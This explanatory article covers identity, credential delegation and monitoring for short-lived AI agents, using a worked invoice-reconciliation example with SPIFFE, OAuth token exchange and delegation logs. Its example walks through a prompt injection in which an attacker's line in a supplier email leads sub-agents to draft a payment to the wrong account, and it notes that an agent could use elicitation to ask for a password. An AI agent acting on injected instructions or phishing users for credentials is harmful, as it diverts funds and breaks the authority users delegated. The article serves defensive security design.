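# Security monitoring of multi-agent AI systems with short-lived agents and delegated identities

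## How a multi-agent workflow uses identities and credentials

Security monitoring of multi-agent AI systems means recording and checking what groups of cooperating AI agents do in an organisation's computer systems, so that defenders can detect misuse, stop it, and later work out who was responsible. In these systems, one agent splits a task into parts and starts other agents to do them, many of which run for only seconds or minutes. Each agent has to prove its identity and what it is allowed to do, and may be able to pass some of its permissions to another agent. Defenders therefore have to trace permissions between agents that may have stopped running before anyone reads the logs.

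### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, applies the term to systems that act on decisions the model makes as they run, but not to chatbots that only produce text. "Agent" can mean either a design or a running program. A design (a model, some instructions, a list of tools) can stay unchanged for months. An *agent instance* is one running copy of a design, from its start to its end. If ten employees use the same assistant at the same moment, ten instances are running, and after a security incident an investigator usually needs to know which one caused it.

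Agents affect the world outside the model through *tool calls*. The program hosting the model gives it a list describing the available tools, which might search a mailbox, query a database or create a payment. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before it picks its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, defines a tool call broadly as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. Under this definition, reading a file and deleting it are both tool calls.

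An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task into parts and starts or calls other agents, which are its *sub-agents*. A *credential* is data, such as a key, certificate or token, that a program presents to prove its identity or its permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an orchestrator that revises its plan as results arrive and may hand parts of the task to agents with their own identities and credentials. What the whole workflow can reach therefore depends on which agents join it.

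Most of the connections described below use one of two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. In MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application the user works in, and it opens a separate client for each server. One server might offer files and another a database. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

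The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026.

MCP and A2A both limit what any one observer can see. In MCP, the host keeps the full conversation and servers cannot see into each other. This protects privacy, but each server's log holds only a fragment of the task. The version that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July also removed protocol-level sessions and the header that identified them, so a server operator needs some other identifier to tell that two requests belong to the same task. A2A is designed on the assumption that the other agent is opaque. Ghumare (2026) points out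 in *A2A v1.0* that the caller gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

### Maya's invoices

Maya, who works in a company's finance department, asks the company's assistant to reconcile the month's supplier invoices against the ledger and draft payments for the ones that match. The assistant, an orchestrator, starts three sub-agents.

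| Agent instance | What it may do | What it may not do | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Start the three sub-agents and pass them part of Maya's authority | Release payments | 10:00:00 to 10:04:20 |
| Mail reader | Read the invoices mailbox | Send or delete mail | 10:00:10 to 10:01:20 |
| Ledger reader | Read supplier records and open entries | Change the ledger | 10:01:25 to 10:02:55 |
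| Payment drafter | Create draft payments | Release them | 10:03:10 to 10:03:50 |

Maya is allowed to do more than all the agents combined. She can send mail, correct ledger entries and release payments up to a limit. By 10:05 every agent has stopped, and the drafts are waiting for her in the payment system.

One of the invoices came from someone who had broken into a supplier's mail account. It contains a line meant for software, worded as an instruction to pay into a bank account other than the one in the ledger. *Prompt injection* happens when an agent follows text like this, found in data it reads, as if it were an instruction. According to Surapani and colleagues, it works because the model treats all the text in front of it as equally authoritative, whatever its source. The harm depends more on what the agent and those after it have permission to do than on how clever the text is.

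Suppose the mail reader copies the line into its summary, the orchestrator passes the summary on, and the payment drafter creates a draft with the wrong account number. This can happen even though the mail reader has no access to payments and the payment drafter never opened the mailbox. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks only for a summary of some invoices, and the orchestrator passes a request hidden in one of them to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. Checking that limit would have caught the problem in their case. Maya's case has no such limit to check, because she asked for draft payments and the drafter had permission to make them.

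### Who asks whom for what

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, and *authorization* determines whether that party may do what it is requesting. Even if the payment system authenticates the payment drafter, that doesn't establish whether Maya wanted this payment to go to this account. South separates two authentication problems that arise when an agent acts for a person. The service has to verify the agent software, and somebody also has to verify the person and record what she meant to delegate.

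Surapani and colleagues treat a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal, not as authorization. A component outside the model, called the *policy enforcement point*, must then allow or block the call.

Most of these systems use OAuth for authorization, a standard from 2012 that lets an application use somebody's data without holding that person's password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data typically asked for the password and stored it. The application could then do anything the user could, and the user could only cut it off by changing the password, which cut off every other application that used it too.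 *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that would replace the 2012 text, defines four roles. The *resource owner* can grant access, the *client* wants access, the *authorization server* issues permission, and the *resource server* holds the data.

In the example Maya is the resource owner. The mailbox belongs to her employer, but her job lets her grant access to it. The mail reader is the client, the company's login service is the authorization server and the mail server is the resource server. The exchange then runs as follows:

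1. The mail reader asks, by way of the login service, for permission to read the invoices mailbox.
2. Maya approves.
3. The mail reader receives a grant, which represents her approval.
4. The mail reader authenticates itself to the login service and presents the grant.
5. The login service checks both and issues an *access token*.
6. The mail reader sends the token to the mail server along with its request.
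7. The mail server checks the token and returns the messages.

In practice, Maya would probably approve once at the start, or a company policy would replace her approval, since she is unlikely to click "approve" for an agent that runs for seventy seconds. The sub-agents would then get narrower tokens based on that approval or policy.

An access token is a string that stands for a particular permission, with an expiry time and usually a *scope*, a label for the kind of access it allows. The authorization server defines the scopes, the client requests the ones it needs, and the resource server has to enforce them. A read-only mail scope would stop the mail reader from sending anything. But scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues observe that an ordinary scope for sending email does not encode the task, the recipient or the person behind the request. The same would be true of a "draft payments"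 scope, which would allow the draft with the wrong account number.

OAuth also has the authorization server apply the company's policy when it issues a token. From then on, the resource server only has to check that the token is valid and covers the request. Hardt and colleagues present this as a simplification, and for a busy company it is one, because dozens of servers no longer need synchronised copies of the policy. But Maya gave her approval at 10:00:00, before any agent had opened an invoice, and none of the seven steps requires a second review once the attacker's text has entered the workflow.

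Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When it is used, a protected MCP server acts as the OAuth resource server and the MCP client acts as the OAuth client. The server often has to access another system to answer a request. For example, the ledger reader might call an MCP server that queries the ledger database. South found in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the system behind it, and that developers often built their own method. If that method is a single shared account, the database log identifies the MCP server but not the ledger reader or Maya.

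### The principal hierarchy

Surapani and colleagues arrange all these parties in what they call a principal hierarchy. A *principal* is a person, organisation or program whose authority can be represented, limited and audited. There are five layers:

- Layer 0 is the human user, here Maya. Every later action should trace back to something she delegated, and she should be able to contest it afterwards.
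- Layer 1 is the operator, here Maya's employer, which chooses the model and the tools, sets policy and hands out credentials. The operator can forbid something a user asks for.
- Layer 2 is the orchestrator. Surapani and colleagues do not treat it as a trusted decision-maker, so its proposals need checking like any others.
- Layer 3 holds the sub-agents. They can bring separate memories, hidden instructions and credentials of their own, and each of these gives authority a chance to drift.
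- Layer 4 holds the tool endpoints: the mail server, the ledger database and the payment system.

The layers rank authority but don't show how agents are connected. A real workflow can branch, merge, or pass work between agents on the same layer.

Surapani and colleagues keep a second structure for information, which records where each piece of content came from and where it can go. The mail server is at the bottom of the authority structure, as something agents need permission to use, but in the information structure it is a source, and the attacker's line came from it. A check on authority alone would pass the altered draft, because every hand-off from Maya through the orchestrator to the payment drafter is valid. To catch it, a monitoring system also has to establish that the account number came from an email and not from the ledger.

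### What conventional monitoring relies on

Security teams have traditionally monitored people, service accounts and machines. People keep their accounts for as long as they keep their jobs. A service account is an identity that an organisation gives to a program, such as the one that makes nightly backups, and it commonly lasts for years. Machines' names and addresses change slowly. Because these identities are stable, monitoring software can build a *baseline*, a description of normal behaviour, and raise an alert when something departs from it, such as Maya's account logging in from a new country or the backup account opening payroll files. Investigation is also fairly direct. Surapani and colleagues note that in a conventional application, investigators can trace a logged change to a session, and the session to a user who logged in.

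This arrangement makes three assumptions that do not hold in Maya's workflow: the actor persists, the actor is the one who made the request, and the steps from request to effect are fixed in code.

The payment drafter existed for only forty seconds, so an analyst has no past behaviour to compare it with and, by the time they read an alert, no running program to inspect or shut down. Surapani and colleagues list short life among the properties that set agents apart and note that the effects of these agents' actions can last, but they give no measured lifetimes. Booth and colleagues ask the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only as long as the task. Some agents run for much longer. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) stresses tasks that continue long after the user's first request, which raises the concern that a permission will outlast its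 purpose. A company will probably have both short-lived and long-running agents, and a baseline of normal behaviour built for one kind will fit the other badly.

Maya asked for the drafts, but an agent created them. If the payment system logs only her name, the record shows *impersonation*, in which one principal acts but only the other is visible. With *delegation*, the record would name both. South reports that services often log an agent's call in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action. If the system logs only the agent's name, the trail stops at a program that no longer exists. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations said they could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure is self-reported, not audited, but it suggests that records often fail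 to link an agent's actions to a person.

Agents break the assumption of a fixed route most thoroughly. In an ordinary invoice program, a developer specifies in code that mail goes to a parser, the parser's output goes to the ledger check, and so on, and a security reviewer can read and approve that sequence. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with agent workflows, in which agents work out the sequence at runtime from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. The same request from Maya might lead the orchestrator to start a fourth agent tomorrow, or to call the ledger reader twice. The set of possible routes can also grow with no change to the code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email or payments because somebody added a tool. An *access path* is a sequence of delegations, messages and permissions through which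 a principal or a piece of text can affect a resource, and in these systems some access paths first appear while the task is running.

A NIST blog post, drawing on public comments on the paper by Booth and colleagues, argues that identity management has faced many of these difficulties for decades, and Tabata makes much the same point about OAuth. They are largely right about the first two assumptions. Cloud platforms ran programs that lasted for seconds well before language models could call tools, and shared service accounts have long hidden the person behind a request. The argument is weaker for the third assumption, because older automation, such as a backup job, does not choose its next step after reading a supplier's email. Surapani and colleagues seem about right in saying that the security principles are old, but that existing mechanisms do not yet handle the combination of many principals,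 a probabilistic planner, and untrusted text that can influence what the planner does.

Official guidance is still in progress. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a summary of the comments it received and, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, accepts further feedback on a rolling basis.

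## Identity for an agent that exists for minutes

When the payment system logs a draft with the wrong account number, the log entry has to identify what created the draft. "The payment drafter" could mean the agent's design or the particular instance that ran, and an investigator may also need to know which model the instance ran on and which task it was doing.

### Four meanings of "the agent's identity"

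The *model* is the trained weights and architecture. Maya's four agents may all run on the same model, along with agents at thousands of other companies. The *role* is the design and the permissions an operator gives it, for example version 7 of the payment drafter. The *instance* is the copy that ran from 10:03:10 to 10:03:50. The *task session* is one piece of work for one requester, such as Maya's reconciliation, in which all four instances took part.

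In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) separate the model, the configured agent and the running workload in much the same way. They warn that conflating them produces solutions that don't fit the problem. Their fourth type of identity is delegated identity, the authority a person or organisation has lent the agent. A task session is narrower, because Maya could lend the same authority for two jobs on the same morning and each job would have its own session.

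In an ordinary run nobody needs to choose between the four. They come apart in cases like these:

| Hard case | Model | Role | Instance | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instance restarts from saved state | Same | Same | New | Same |
| One instance serves two users | One | One | One | Two |
| Two copies share a key | Same | Same | Two, but they look like one from outside | One or two |
| Tools or instructions change mid-task | Same | Changed | Same | Same |

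Suppose the ledger reader crashes at 10:02:00 and its host starts a second copy from the saved conversation. The second copy needs its own identifier, because it may run on a different machine with a different credential. It also needs a pointer to the first copy, because the saved conversation can contain text that the second copy never fetched. Without the pointer, an investigator would see an agent acting on an instruction with no apparent source.

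If the company keeps one ledger reader running all day for the whole finance department, the instance identifier no longer identifies the requester, so each call must also carry a session identifier. It is also harder to rule out that text from one person's task influenced another's. Microsoft notes that agent memory is typically a shared store that the software filters by session when it retrieves data, so keeping sessions separate depends on the filter working correctly.

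When agents share an API key (a fixed string that a program sends to gain access to a service), log entries don show which of them made a call, or whether the caller had stolen the key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared API keys for their agents, while 21.9% treated agents as independent identities.

In the last and most awkward case, somebody gives the orchestrator a new tool at 10:02. The instance and session continue, but the orchestrator no longer matches the design the operator approved. If the change adds permissions, it is safer to end the instance and start another under a new role version. For smaller edits, a dated change record is probably enough. Neither measure would have detected what happened to Maya, because the attacker's instruction arrived as data and didn't change the operator's settings.

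### Issuing an identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A *workload identity* is a cryptographic identity that an organisation gives to a running program rather than to a person. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server signs the identities, and a helper program on each machine hands them out. The helper is called an "agent" in the documentation, but it contains no AI.

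*Attestation* here means checking facts about a machine or program against sources other than the program itself. The sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* would run as follows for the payment drafter:

1. Before any of this happens, an operator registers a name, such as `finance/payment-drafter`, together with the conditions a program must meet to receive it.
2. When the machine starts, the helper proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it passes the server an identity document from Amazon, and the server checks the document with Amazon. The server then gives the helper a certificate of its own.
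3. The helper downloads the registrations that apply to its machine, obtains a signed certificate for each one and stores them.
4. At 10:03:10 the payment drafter starts and requests its identity through a local connection. It presents no password or key.
5. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system, then looks up facts about that process, such as the user account it runs under.
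6. The helper compares these facts with the registered conditions and returns the matching certificate, which it already has in storage.
7. The payment drafter connects to the payment system. Each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

SPIRE can issue either an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed string that a program attaches to a request. By default the certificate lasts one hour and the token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The helper replaces a certificate once half its lifetime has passed, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. This replacement, called *rotation*, ensures that a long-running program always has a valid certificate. Servers stop accepting the old certificate when it expires.

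The payment drafter runs too briefly for its certificate to be rotated. It receives a stored certificate that may be up to thirty minutes old, so the certificate expires between roughly 10:33 and 11:03. The agent stopped at 10:03:50, which leaves the certificate valid for at least another half-hour with no legitimate program to use it.

### What attestation proves

A successful attestation proves that a process with certain properties was running, at the time of the request, on a machine that had passed its own check. The result depends on the operating system and the cloud provider reporting accurately, and on who can edit the registrations.

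It also depends on how strict the conditions are. SPIRE can check a program's Unix user, its container image (the packaged copy of its code) or its service account in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. A condition that specifies only the Unix user "finance" admits every program running under that account. Specifying the exact image is much stricter, since altered code in a different image would fail the check.

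Even a strict condition can fail to identify which instance is running. If two payment drafters on the same machine match the same registration, they receive the same stored certificate, which is the shared-key problem again, even in a well-run SPIRE installation. If the company's software runs the orchestrator and its sub-agents in a single process, SPIRE finds only one process ID and cannot tell them apart.

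Attestation does not verify the instructions the agent is following. A program can run from exactly the approved image and still load its instructions from a database, call a model on another company's servers and read an email from an attacker. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. In Maya's case, every attestation would succeed, including the payment drafter's, even while it was writing down the wrong account number.

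### How much a short lifetime helps

In the August 2026 NIST post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that developers often give agents long-lived API keys because this is the fastest way to get a prototype working. Anyone who has such a key can use it, so it does not prove identity, and people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies commonly deploy short-lived agents, but according to the post, not all of them realise that credentials and authorizations need to be short-lived too.

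The benefit is easy to estimate. If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any moment of its lifetime, the time remaining is on average half the lifetime:

- A key valid for 90 days stays useful for 45 days on average.
- A five-minute token stays useful for 2.5 minutes, which is 25,920 times shorter.
- A one-hour SPIRE certificate stays useful for 45 minutes. The average is higher than thirty minutes because rotation replaces each certificate at the halfway point, so a thief who takes the current one always gets at least half an hour.

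The comparison between the token and the certificate is not quite fair, because an ordinary token is a *bearer token*, which anyone holding it can use, while using the certificate also requires its private key. NIST points to a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which similarly ties a token to a key, so a token copied from a log is useless without that key.

Short credential lifetimes work best against leaks that an attacker discovers late. If a five-minute token ends up in a log file and an attacker finds it the next morning, it will have expired, whereas a 90-day key from the same log would probably still work. But software can do a lot in 2.5 minutes. The payment drafter finished its whole job in forty seconds, and a thief's program could do the same. An attacker who keeps control of the machine can also take each new credential as it arrives. The short lifetime then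 only limits how long the misuse continues after the company removes the attacker.

NIST's distinction between credentials and authorizations also matters here. If a program can keep exchanging a 90-day approval for new five-minute tokens, its authority still lasts for 90 days.

In Maya's case, the right agent used the right credential before it expired, and nobody stole anything. A ten-second credential would have authorized the same draft, and the draft remains in the payment system after the credential expires.

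Very short certificate lifetimes also make programs more vulnerable to outages, since every renewal needs a working server. SPIRE lets an operator set an availability target, which is the length of outage that programs should survive. The target must be at least 24 hours, and certificates must last at least 12 hours longer than the target. For agents to keep working through a day without the SPIRE server, their certificates must therefore last at least 36 hours.

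### Whether SPIFFE suits agents this brief

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival system called the Agent Identity Protocol, argues that SPIFFE is a poor fit for short-lived agents because SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure and issuing a certificate takes too long when an orchestrator creates agents on the fly. NIST is more favourable. In its August post, it lists SPIFFE and OAuth among the standards that give agent systems a critical starting point, though it accepts that these standards will need to evolve.

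Prakash's argument about delay applies to SPIRE when every agent instance needs its own name, but not when the operator has registered the payment drafter as a role. With a role, the certificate is already on the machine before the agent starts, and fetching it is a local lookup. With a name for each instance, somebody has to register the name first. By default the server reloads its list of registrations every five seconds, and each helper synchronises with the server every five seconds, so a new name could take around ten seconds to become usable, which is a quarter of the payment drafter's lifetime. Prakash's comparison with SPIFFE gives no measured issuance time, so the size of the delay in practice is unclear.

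The infrastructure objection is serious for a small team with no SPIRE server, but a large company may already run one. Prakash names Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, and also accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for stable programs inside a Kubernetes cluster.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) demonstrates a working compromise in which SPIRE certificates identify the long-running services and a separate token identifies the user and the agent for each request. Red Hat chose this split because SPIRE manages workloads that register when a company deploys them, whereas users come and go with each login. Agents that last forty seconds are more like logins than services, so the same reasoning probably applies to them.

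### What the major cloud products do

Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all attach an agent's identity to something more durable than a single run.

Google Cloud gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours, and ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate. The identity comes from the hosted resource, so if an operator deletes an agent and deploys an exact replacement, the replacement gets a new identity and the operator has to grant its permissions again. Deploying an agent through AWS's hosting service creates a workload identity, which AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes as stable across environments.

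Microsoft Entra Agent ID comes closest to supporting identities for brief tasks. An orchestrator can create a temporary identity at runtime and delete it when the session ends. Microsoft warns that creating an identity adds an unpredictable delay, and advises against creating them in high volume, such as one per meeting or document. For those cases it recommends a shared identity with session identifiers in the application. Microsoft also recommends one identity per logical agent in its planning guide, and says copies of the same code don't need their own.

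On another page, Microsoft recommends a unique identity "per agent instance". "Instance" most likely means a separately deployed agent rather than each running copy, because Microsoft tells operators in the next sentence not to share identities between different agents.

Agents with separate identities can still depend on the same credentials. In Microsoft's design, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. A shared template, called a blueprint, holds them and obtains tokens for every identity created from it. If Maya's mail reader and payment drafter came from one blueprint, an intruder who took the blueprint's credentials could act as either agent. Datadog Security Labs notes that compromising one blueprint can expose more identities than compromising a single registration under Microsoft's older application model. Microsoft recommends using separate blueprints for agents that run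 in separate security environments.

### One identity per instance, or one per role

If Maya's company runs 200 workflows like hers every day, each with four agents, it creates 4 × 200 × 365 = 292,000 agent instances a year. The company can give each instance its own identity, or keep four role identities and attach a session label to each action.

The need to trace actions to a particular copy of an agent is a reason to give each copy its own identity. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the software company Solo.io, argues that copies of an agent, unlike copies of a web server, are not interchangeable, because each has read different material and may act differently. Kubernetes normally gives all copies under one service account the same SPIFFE identity, and the post proposes adding an instance number to the name. Microsoft disagrees, saying that separate identities for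 copies add overhead "without any audit, access control, or accountability benefit".

That goes too far for agents. If two payment drafters run at once and only one has read the attacker's line, the company needs to be able to tell them apart. Microsoft's alternative can make this possible if the label identifies the instance as well as the session, and if the agent doesn't write the label itself. An agent that has read a malicious email could write the wrong label, so the program hosting the agent should add it, or the login service should include it in the signed token.

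Giving identities to roles takes less work than giving them to individual agent instances. Signing certificates is a small part of that work, since the yearly total averages 800 a day and SPIRE's default limit allows 500 signing requests per second from one address. Most of the work is registering 800 names a day, waiting for each to become usable, deleting them afterwards and writing access rules that cover them all. The Solo.io post acknowledges that it has no answer yet for the access rules. A partial answer is to write the rules for the role part of the name and use the instance part only for attribution.

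Log volume is a minor concern. Recording the start and end of every instance produces 1,600 records a day, or 584,000 a year. At one kilobyte each, a year's records would take up less than 0.6 gigabytes. The company needs these records whether or not each instance has its own identity, so separate identities add only the records of creating and deleting each name.

For most agents, a role identity with a signed instance and session label is the better choice. Separate identities are worth the trouble when a mistake would be serious, or when defenders may need to shut off one copy without stopping the rest. If Maya's company gave separate identities only to its payment drafters, it would need 73,000 of them a year.

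*Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the identity company SpruceID, recommends a similar division in response to Booth and colleagues' question about fixed or temporary identity data. The agent would keep a persistent identity for accountability, but its permissions would last only for a task or session. This is compatible with NIST's advice, because an agent can keep the same name for years while each credential that proves it lasts for minutes.

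### Birth and end records

An *agent registry* is an inventory of the agents an organisation has approved. Microsoft's entries include an identifier, the blueprint and a sponsor, who is the person or group accountable for the agent. AWS's directory stores details such as an agent's name and when it was created and last updated. SpruceID would add the agent's hardware and software context, its permissions and the chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person.

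A registry can tell an investigator that version 7 of the payment drafter exists and who looks after it. It takes a separate record to establish that a copy started at 10:03:10. The host should write that record, since an agent that crashes cannot report its own end. For the payment drafter, the two records might contain the following:

| Record | What the host writes down | Example |
|---|---|---|
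| Birth | Instance identifier and start time | Drafter 8f21, 10:03:10 |
| Birth | Task session and the instance that started it | Maya's reconciliation, started by orchestrator 3c07 |
| Birth | Role version and accountable team | Payment drafter version 7, finance systems |
| Birth | Model version, with fingerprints of the instructions and tool list | Values that match the approved version |
| Birth | Machine, and the program properties that attestation checked | Machine 12, approved container image |
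| Birth | Credential serial number and expiry | Certificate 5519, expires 10:41:00 |
| Birth | Earlier instance that this one continues | None |
| End | Time and cause | 10:03:50, task finished |
| End | Credentials that are still valid | Certificate 5519 |
| End | Work or agents left behind | Three draft payments, no agents |

The fingerprints are short codes calculated from the text, so any change to the instructions or tools produces a different code. If either changes while the agent runs, the host adds a dated change record with the new code. If the whole machine fails, no end record appears, so another service has to mark the instance as presumed ended and note when it last responded.

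The underlying products do not necessarily keep this history. SPIRE's audit log is off by default. SPIRE can delete a registration automatically at a set time, but its documentation describes this as a data-management feature, not a security feature. Deleting an agent on Google Cloud leaves its permission grants in place but inactive until someone removes them. Agents that employees run on their own laptops may be missing from the registry, and NIST warns that such local deployments make a central inventory hard to maintain.

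The end record is useful even when nothing has gone wrong with the agent. Certificate 5519 stays valid for 37 minutes after the payment drafter stops, and the payment system cannot determine from the certificate alone that the drafter has stopped. If the payment system receives a request with that certificate at 10:20, a monitor with access to the end record can detect that the request did not come from the instance that received the certificate at 10:03:10.

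## What a credential says about who acts for whom

The birth record links certificate 5519 to payment drafter 8f21, but it does not show whose authority the drafter was using when it created the draft with the wrong account number. That depends on what the drafter presented to the payment system. It could have presented Maya's password, a token that identified only Maya, or a token that identified both Maya and the drafter.

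### Sharing, impersonation and delegation

In *credential sharing*, the agent uses the person's own credential. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal and company credentials. As with a shared API key, nobody can then tell from the credential's use who acted. The problem is worst in fields such as finance that need *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny having authorised an action. Running an agent on Maya's laptop under her account has much the same effect, since other systems treat its actions as hers. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password, and MCP's documentation advises against using it for sensitive information.

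With impersonation, the login service issues a separate token for the agent, but the token identifies only the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation to mean that the system receiving the token cannot distinguish the agent from the user within the rights the token covers. The login service can still restrict the token to one scope, a few minutes or a single use, which it cannot do with a shared password.

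With delegation, the token also identifies the agent. Suppose the drafter creates the bad draft at 10:03:41. In simplified form, the payment system would log one of these lines:

```
Sharing        10:03:41 create_draft D-1182 user=maya auth=password
Impersonation  10:03:41 create_draft D-1182 user=maya auth=token id=b71e
Delegation     10:03:41 create_draft D-1182 user=maya auth=token id=c09a
                        actor=payment-drafter/8f21
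```

An investigator who has only that line can answer the following questions:

| Question | Sharing | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority did the draft use? | Maya's | Maya's | Maya's |
| Did Maya or a program create it? | Unknown | Unknown | A program |
| Which agent instance created it? | Unknown | Unknown | Drafter 8f21 |
| Which agent passed on the authority? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, unless the log also keeps earlier actors |
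| Why does the account number differ from the ledger? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The sharing and impersonation lines look almost the same, but the impersonation line is more useful. The drafter had to request token b71e from the login service, which may have recorded which program asked for it, whereas a shared password leaves no comparable record. If both systems log the token's identifier, an investigator can match the two records.

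A delegation record can also fail to reach an older system. South describes a gateway that reads a detailed agent token and replaces it with the plain API key that the system behind it requires. If Maya's company put such a gateway in front of its payment system, only the gateway's log would contain the drafter's identifier, and the activity in the payment system's own log would look like credential sharing.

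### How token exchange produces a delegated token

In OAuth's basic flow, Maya approves one client and that client gets a token. The flow has no step in which the orchestrator passes her authority on to the payment drafter. Token exchange adds that step by letting a program send the login service a token it already holds and ask for a different one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the specification as RFC 8693 in January 2020.

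For the payment drafter, this would happen twice:

1. Maya starts the task, and the assistant receives an access token for her.
2. The orchestrator sends this token to the login service as the *subject token*, which identifies the party it wants to act for. It also sends an *actor token*, which identifies the orchestrator itself.
3. The login service authenticates the orchestrator, checks both tokens and applies the company's policy. It returns a token that identifies Maya as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor.
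4. At 10:03:10 the orchestrator starts the drafter and gives it this token. The token is valid only at the login service, so the drafter can exchange it but cannot use it to create a payment.
5. The drafter sends the orchestrator's token as the new subject token, with its own identity token as the actor token. It asks for permission to create drafts in the payment system.
6. The login service repeats its checks and issues a token for the payment system.
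7. The drafter sends this token to the payment system with its request.

The standard makes it optional to authenticate the program requesting the exchange, but Jones and colleagues warn that without authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. A request can also be broader than the task needs, because every scope it lists applies to every service it lists, so two scopes and two services make four permissions. If the drafter requested "read" and "create" for the ledger and the payment system together, it would be requesting permission to create ledger entries, which Maya's task does not need.

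The tokens here are JWTs, and each field in a JWT is called a *claim*. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Maya, and the `act` claim identifies the actor. The `may_act` claim identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor. If the orchestrator's token contains a `may_act` claim for the payment drafter, the login service can check that claim before issuing the drafter's token.

`may_act` is awkward to use with short-lived agents. The orchestrator obtains its token at about 10:00, three minutes before drafter 8f21 exists, so the claim can identify the drafter's role but not the instance. The claim also describes only one party, so an orchestrator with three sub-agents would need three tokens, or the login service would have to rely on its own policy.

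After the second exchange, the contents of the drafter's token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796119690,
  "scope": "drafts.create",
  "sub": "maya@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-drafter/8f21",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator/3c07"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the login service that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the system that should accept it. The `exp` claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:08:10 UTC on 1 December 2026, five minutes after the drafter started.

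The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest. Authority passed from Maya to the orchestrator to the drafter, so the token lists the drafter before the orchestrator.

The token contains less information about each hand-off than its structure suggests. Jones and colleagues allow only identifying details inside an `act` claim, so the claim does not record when, or with what scope, the orchestrator received Maya's authority. If the orchestrator exchanges a token twice, the orchestrator's identifier may appear twice, because the standard does not specify whether a login service should merge repeated actors. An investigator could mistake the repeat for a second hand-off.

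Token exchange does not guarantee a delegation record either. The actor token is optional, and a request without one produces impersonation. Even when a program sends an actor token, the login service's configuration determines whether the new token identifies both parties. A developer can therefore omit the actor token and still get a token that works, but the drafter's identifier will be missing from every log. A security team should inspect the tokens its login service issues before relying on them.

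The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking either one leaves the other valid until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on cancellations. If Maya cancelled the task at 10:03:20 and the login service revoked her original token, the drafter's token could still work until 10:08:10.

### Earlier actors are for information only

RFC 8693 requires a system that receives the drafter's token to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment system may therefore consider Maya, the scope, the expiry time and drafter 8f21, but not orchestrator 3c07. If an unapproved orchestrator had started the drafter and the token were otherwise the same, the payment system would have to make the same decision.

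The login service can stop this earlier by refusing the exchange when the drafter presents the orchestrator's token, because the orchestrator is still the current actor in that token. In a longer chain, each agent is the current actor only until the next exchange, so a policy meant to exclude that agent has to apply before then.

The rule covers only access decisions, so a monitor can still use the nested actors to raise alerts. It can compare them with the birth records that the host keeps. The birth record for drafter 8f21 lists orchestrator 3c07 as the instance that started it, so a token for 8f21 listing a different orchestrator, or none, should raise an alert. Without this check, a software update could drop the nested actors from tokens and the loss could go unnoticed for months, because no system needs them to grant access.

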